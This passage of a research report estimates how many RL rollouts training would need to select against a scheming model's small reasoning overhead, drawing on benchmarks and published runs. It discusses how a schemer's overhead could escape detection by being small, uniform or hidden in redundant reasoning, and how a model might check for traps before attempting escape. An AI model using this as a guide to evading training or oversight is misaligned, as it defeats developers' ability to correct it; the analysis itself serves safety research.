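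The critic's bias matters more for detecting a reward gap of 0.001 than for improving overall accuracy. Suppose one of two habits leads to a pass rate 0.001 higher than the other, but the critic's predictions for answers that show the better habit are 0.002 too low. An update based entirely on those predictions would favour the worse habit, and more rollouts would make it do so more reliably. This problem does not arise when the critic serves only as a baseline, because errors in a properly constructed baseline add noise without changing the average update.

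## Would a training run notice a 0.1% reasoning overhead?

Carlsmith's 0.1% is a share of compute, while training responds to reward. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how much a model gains from reasoning longer. Suppose that accuracy rises by 10 percentage points each time the amount of useful reasoning doubles. A model that spends a share f of its reasoning on something else then has a reward gap of

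δ = 0.10 × log₂(1/(1 − f)) ≈ 0.144f

compared with a model that spends it all on the task. For f = 0.001, the gap is 0.00014. In an answer of 30,000 tokens, the overhead would be 30 tokens, about one sentence.

If σ is 0.5 and half the rollouts carry the overhead, the standard test needs about 380 million rollouts to detect a reward gap of 0.00014. The gap equals one standard error at about 48 million rollouts. If only 1% of rollouts carry the overhead, the standard test needs about 9.5 billion (own calculations).

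The largest published total is probably the long ScaleRL run's 15.2 million rollouts. The standard test at equal shares needs 25 times as many, and 71 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million. The accumulated evidence would still point against the overhead 71% of the time in the ScaleRL run and 63% of the time in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, compared with about 54% in a run of half a million rollouts (own calculations).

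Besides the 10 points, the conversion assumes that 0.1% of the steps inside the network are equivalent to 0.1% of the reasoning tokens, and that the overhead displaces useful reasoning instead of making the answer slightly longer.

### How much accuracy does longer reasoning buy?

The logarithmic form has some support. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports roughly log-linear returns to longer answers on most tasks. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on competitive programming rose linearly with the logarithm of average answer length across RL checkpoints.

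For many tasks, accuracy probably rises by less than 10 points per doubling of reasoning tokens. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out from a series of images which controls someone applied to a physical apparatus. On 200 six-step questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 59.5% right with an average of 472 reasoning tokens, 67.0% with 1,218 and 74.0% with 3,287. That is about 5.2 points per doubling, with a standard error of about 1.7 points from the number of questions alone (own calculation).

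The accuracy gained from more reasoning also tends to shrink as reasoning gets longer. In the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), accuracy on MMMU, a set of questions that combine text and images, rose from 61.6% to 76.0% as the token limit went from 1,000 to 16,000. The four doublings added 6.1, 4.6, 2.9 and 0.8 points. The model may have used far fewer tokens than the highest limits allowed.

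On some tasks, more reasoning barely changes accuracy or even lowers it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort with almost no change in accuracy. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. In the range where accuracy fell, a model would score higher by reasoning less.

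The table applies the formula to three slopes and a flat stretch. All figures are this report's own calculations for the standard test, with σ = 0.5 and equal shares.

| Gain per doubling of reasoning | Gap for a 0.1% overhead | Rollouts, 0.1% overhead | Rollouts, 1% overhead | Rollouts, 10% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points (assumed) | 0.00014 | 380 million | 3.7 million | 34,000 |
| 5.2 points (GPT-6.1 Sol, *CaveBench*) | 0.000075 | 1.4 billion | 13.9 million | 127,000 |
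| 0.8 points (Skywork-R1V3, last doubling) | 0.000012 | 59 billion | 583 million | 5.3 million |
| 0 points (flat stretch) | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough | no number is enough |

At 10 points per doubling, both DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the long ScaleRL run could detect a 1% overhead, and almost every published reasoning run could detect a 10% overhead. At 5.2 points per doubling, only the ScaleRL run could detect the 1% overhead. If only 1% of rollouts carry the overhead, detecting it takes about 25 times as many rollouts. Even at the steepest slope, a 10% overhead then takes about 860,000 rollouts to detect, and a 1% overhead takes 94 million, more than any published run used.

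No benchmark can establish that a slope is exactly zero, and most evaluations could not detect a gain of 0.2 points per doubling. But at that slope, a run would need about 940 billion rollouts to detect a 0.1% overhead (own calculation), so the difference between that slope and zero has no practical importance here.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, comes closest to directly measuring the effect of a 10% overhead. High reasoning effort made GPT-5.6 Terra use 12% more tokens and changed its average score by −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7). At 10 points per doubling of tokens, the increase should have added about 1.6 points. The top of the interval corresponds to about 4 points per doubling (own calculations).

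However, effort settings change more than the amount of reasoning. On *CaveBench*, moving Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from medium to high effort raised its reasoning tokens by only 9%, but accuracy fell from 21.5% to 8.0%. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of software tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning can therefore come from looking up the answer.

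### Overhead that varies by degree

A model's overhead can vary between rollouts. It might devote 0.05% of its reasoning to strategic questions in one rollout and 0.3% in another. Let x be the overhead in a rollout, s the standard deviation of x among answers to the same prompt, and b the reward lost per unit of overhead, which is about 0.144 at 10 points per doubling.

Suppose one parameter sets the average overhead μ, and x follows a bell curve around it. The score for that parameter is (x − μ)/s², so the Fisher information F is 1/s². Expected reward changes with μ at the rate −b. Putting these into the earlier formula for drift and random wandering gives a ratio of bs√N/σ, and the standard test needs

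N = 7.85σ²/(b²s²)

When half the rollouts have an overhead of 0.1% and half have none, s is 0.05% and the formula again gives 380 million rollouts. In general, though, the number of rollouts depends on how much the overhead varies, not on its average.

The average overhead is 0.1% in each row below. The figures are this report's own calculations, assuming 10 points per doubling and σ = 0.5.

| How the overhead is distributed | Standard deviation of overhead | Rollouts for the standard test |
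|---|---|---|
| 0.1% in every rollout | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.09% in half, 0.11% in half | 0.01% | 9.4 billion |
| None in half, 0.2% in half | 0.1% | 94 million |
| 1% in one rollout in ten | 0.3% | 10 million |
| 10% in one rollout in a hundred | 1% | 860,000 |

A model that seldom thinks about its strategic position, but does so at length, is thus about 100 times easier to select against than one that spends either nothing or 0.2% of its reasoning on this. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had enough rollouts to detect the overhead in the last row, but not in the others. There, training could shorten the long episodes without affecting a brief thought that occurs every time.

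Simply correlating overhead with reward could give the wrong sign. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark the parts of agents' work that could be deleted without losing anything useful. For Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, successful attempts had a larger share of removable reasoning than failed ones, perhaps because an attempt that is going well leaves more room for repetition. Such a correlation does not bias a policy gradient, because the scores of the possible next tokens average to zero whatever the model has already written. A good start to an answer therefore adds noise to the update for later digressions but does not consistently push the model towards them.

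### Overhead that every rollout carries

If every rollout has the same overhead, x doesn't vary and s is zero, so comparing rewards can't show the overhead's effect. Sampling usually produces some variation in the text, because few tokens have a probability of exactly 1. But if 99.9% of answers contain a sentence that takes up 0.1% of the reasoning, detecting the sentence's effect on reward takes about 94 billion rollouts (own calculation).

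For uniform overhead inside the network, by contrast, the number of rollouts needed depends on how much else in the answers would change if the overhead disappeared. If removing it raised the pass rate by 0.00014 and shifted the distribution of answers by 0.02 nats, the standard test would need about 3.8 million rollouts. With a shift of 0.5 nats, it would need 94 million. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run could detect the gap only if the shift was below about 0.03 nats, and the ScaleRL run only if it was below 0.08 (own calculations). Spread over 10,000 tokens, 0.03 nats is three millionths of a nat per token. Removing a self-contained computation that hardly affects the wording might meet that condition, but the condition seems hard to meet for anything that shapes how the model approaches its tasks.

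Developers could in principle compare a model that schemes with one that doesn't. If repeated runs vary by 0.015, as the fitted ceilings in the ScaleRL experiments suggest, they would need about 170,000 runs of each kind to detect a difference of 0.00014 (own calculation).

Training could also remove uniform overhead in ways that don't require a detectable reward difference between rollouts. One is an inductive bias towards shorter computations. A reply in the discussion below *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects patterns of computation through the behaviour they cause, adds that a network's depth strictly limits how many steps it can do in sequence. Carlsmith mentions another possibility. Once a model has stored the conclusion that it should do well in training, gradient descent might keep the conclusion and discard the long-term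 goal that led to it.

### Why selection may be weak

Models already seem to do far more unnecessary reasoning than 0.1%, which is one reason to doubt that training would remove an overhead that small. Zeng and colleagues deleted repetition and padding from Kimi K3's reasoning while it worked, and had it choose each action again from the shortened text. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, they removed 41% of the reasoning and success went from 89.0% to 89.5%. On MCP-Atlas, where agents have to find and use unfamiliar tools, they removed 46% and success fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success to 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 56.0% on MCP-Atlas.

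A schemer could therefore use the space now filled by repetition without thinking less about the task. Kimi K3 has presumably had a good deal of RL, which left in place removable reasoning several hundred times larger than the 0.1% overhead. This argument assumes that the overhead displaces useless reasoning. That assumption can fail, because text that looks redundant can matter. When Zeng and colleagues deleted marked text from only the first turn on MCP-Atlas, nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went from unsolved to solved.

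The overhead may also displace no other reasoning. *ReasonLab* (2026), an evaluation of prompting methods on multiple-choice questions, found that models at medium effort used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed. A model far below its limit can add a sentence and still finish everything else. Longer work can also leave the result unchanged. Sun and colleagues selected software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, and found that the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at extra-high effort. Their comparison leaves out harder problems, where the extra calls may help.

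The second argument is that training has little to compare if only a few rollouts, or nearly all of them, carry the overhead. This depends on an assumption about how a scheming model would behave, for which there is no direct evidence. A model that settled its strategy early and then acted on it by habit would have a small and uniform overhead. In reasoning models, that overhead might become an even smaller share of the answer as answers grow. A decision that takes 30 tokens is 0.1% of a 30,000-token answer but 0.03% of a 100,000-token one. Detecting the 0.03% overhead with the standard test takes 4.2 billion rollouts (own calculation).

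Finally, the published runs have too few rollouts, and longer reasoning makes each one require more compute. Zhang and colleagues report that with answers averaging 100,000 tokens, a single training step took about four hours on 256 A100 processors. They sampled 32 answers to each of 16 problems per step. At that rate, producing 380 million rollouts would take more than 300 years (own calculation). This conclusion depends on undisclosed runs differing from published ones by no more than a factor of ten or so, which outsiders can't check.

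### Why selection may be stronger

A large developer could run 380 million rollouts if they were short enough. At 24 GPU-seconds each, the figure inferred for the long ScaleRL run, they would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, somewhat less than the pretraining of DeepSeek-R1's base model. At the 2 GPU-seconds of the Search-R1 reproduction, they would take about 210,000 GPU-hours (own calculations). Whether undisclosed runs are big enough therefore depends on their number of rollouts, which can't be worked out from total RL compute alone.

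Repeated stages of training also add evidence. Zhang and colleagues first trained their model with RL to judge whether solutions were correct, then used the result as the starting point for RL on writing solutions. If an overhead lowers reward in both stages, the effects of training against it add up. But published stages are too small for this to change much. Four of Rufus-Air's stages with known counts totaled about 828,000 rollouts, and their combined evidence would favor the higher-reward behavior only 55% of the time for a gap of 0.00014 (own calculation). The effect accumulates only if each stage starts from the previous one's weights and the overhead lowers reward in all of them. A developer who starts again from a new base model loses the accumulated effect, except for whatever passes into the new model through its training data.

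Lower within-prompt variance helps more, but only if the reward gap stays the same. Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the required rollouts from 380 million to 136 million. To need only ScaleRL's 15.2 million, the variance would have to fall to about 0.01, as it does for a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time. But longer reasoning can't add 10 points to a 99% pass rate. If doubling its length adds 1 point, the standard test needs about 1.5 billion rollouts (own calculations), which is more than the original 380 million despite the lower variance.

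A penalty for long answers avoids this problem. *FrogNano* (2026), a recipe for training a small coding agent, gives a successful attempt of n tokens the reward

1 − α ln(n/N)

when n is above a free allowance of N tokens, where α sets the strength of the penalty and N here is a token count. Making such an attempt 0.1% longer costs about 0.001α. At α = 0.144, this equals the gap of 0.00014 derived from accuracy, but it applies only to successful attempts (own calculation).

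The penalty matters most in groups where every attempt succeeds, because differences in length are then the only source of variation. If the logarithm of length has a standard deviation of 0.3 among answers to one prompt, and all the answers exceed the allowance, the standard test would need about 2.8 million rollouts to detect a 0.1% increase in length, whatever the strength of the penalty (own calculation). This is about half of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's total. However, *FrogNano* discards these groups because it filters out prompts whose attempts all pass or all fail before counting the penalty. The remaining groups contain both passes and failures, which add noise to the reward.

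Zhang and colleagues penalized length in another way. They replaced a fixed limit of 90,000 tokens with a random one between 60,000 and 90,000, so the expected reward for a correct answer falls steadily over that range. Adding 0.1% to a correct answer of 70,000 tokens lowers its expected reward by 0.0023, 16 times the assumed gap. But most correct answers were already below 60,000 tokens, where extra length doesn't affect the reward. If one rollout in ten is correct and inside the range, the average gap is 0.00023 and the standard test needs about 144 million rollouts (own calculations). Length penalties also apply only to overhead that appears as extra tokens, so they don't affect reasoning inside a single pass through the network.

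### The cost of looking out for traps

The 0.1% figure may be too low because it leaves out the work of checking for real chances to escape control. This is the best reason to expect stronger selection. Carlsmith thinks this checking could be difficult for models only somewhat more capable than people, particularly if developers audit them closely and keep setting traps. He compares it to planning a crime in a heavily monitored state whose police try to tempt people into committing one. A model may get caught if it checks too little, but more checking leaves it less capacity for its tasks.

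If checking took 1% of the reasoning in half of all rollouts, a run would need 3.7 million rollouts to detect it at 10 points per doubling, and the two largest published runs were large enough. This assumes that checking is both difficult and frequent. The assumption fails if most training tasks look nothing like an opportunity to escape, since the model could then tell at a glance. It might also fail for a model far more capable than its overseers, which could recognise traps easily.

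Mistakes could lower reward more than the checking does. *The behavioral selection model* notes that training might remove schemers that can't tell traps from real opportunities. If a model attempts to escape in 1% of the rollouts that contain a trap, and each attempt lowers its reward by a full point, a few hundred such rollouts would be enough to detect the difference (own calculation). However, training would act on the attempts, and a model can make fewer of them by giving up its goal or by becoming more cautious. Both changes earn the same reward on the traps. More caution might require extra checking, but that would again lower reward only slightly in each of many rollouts.
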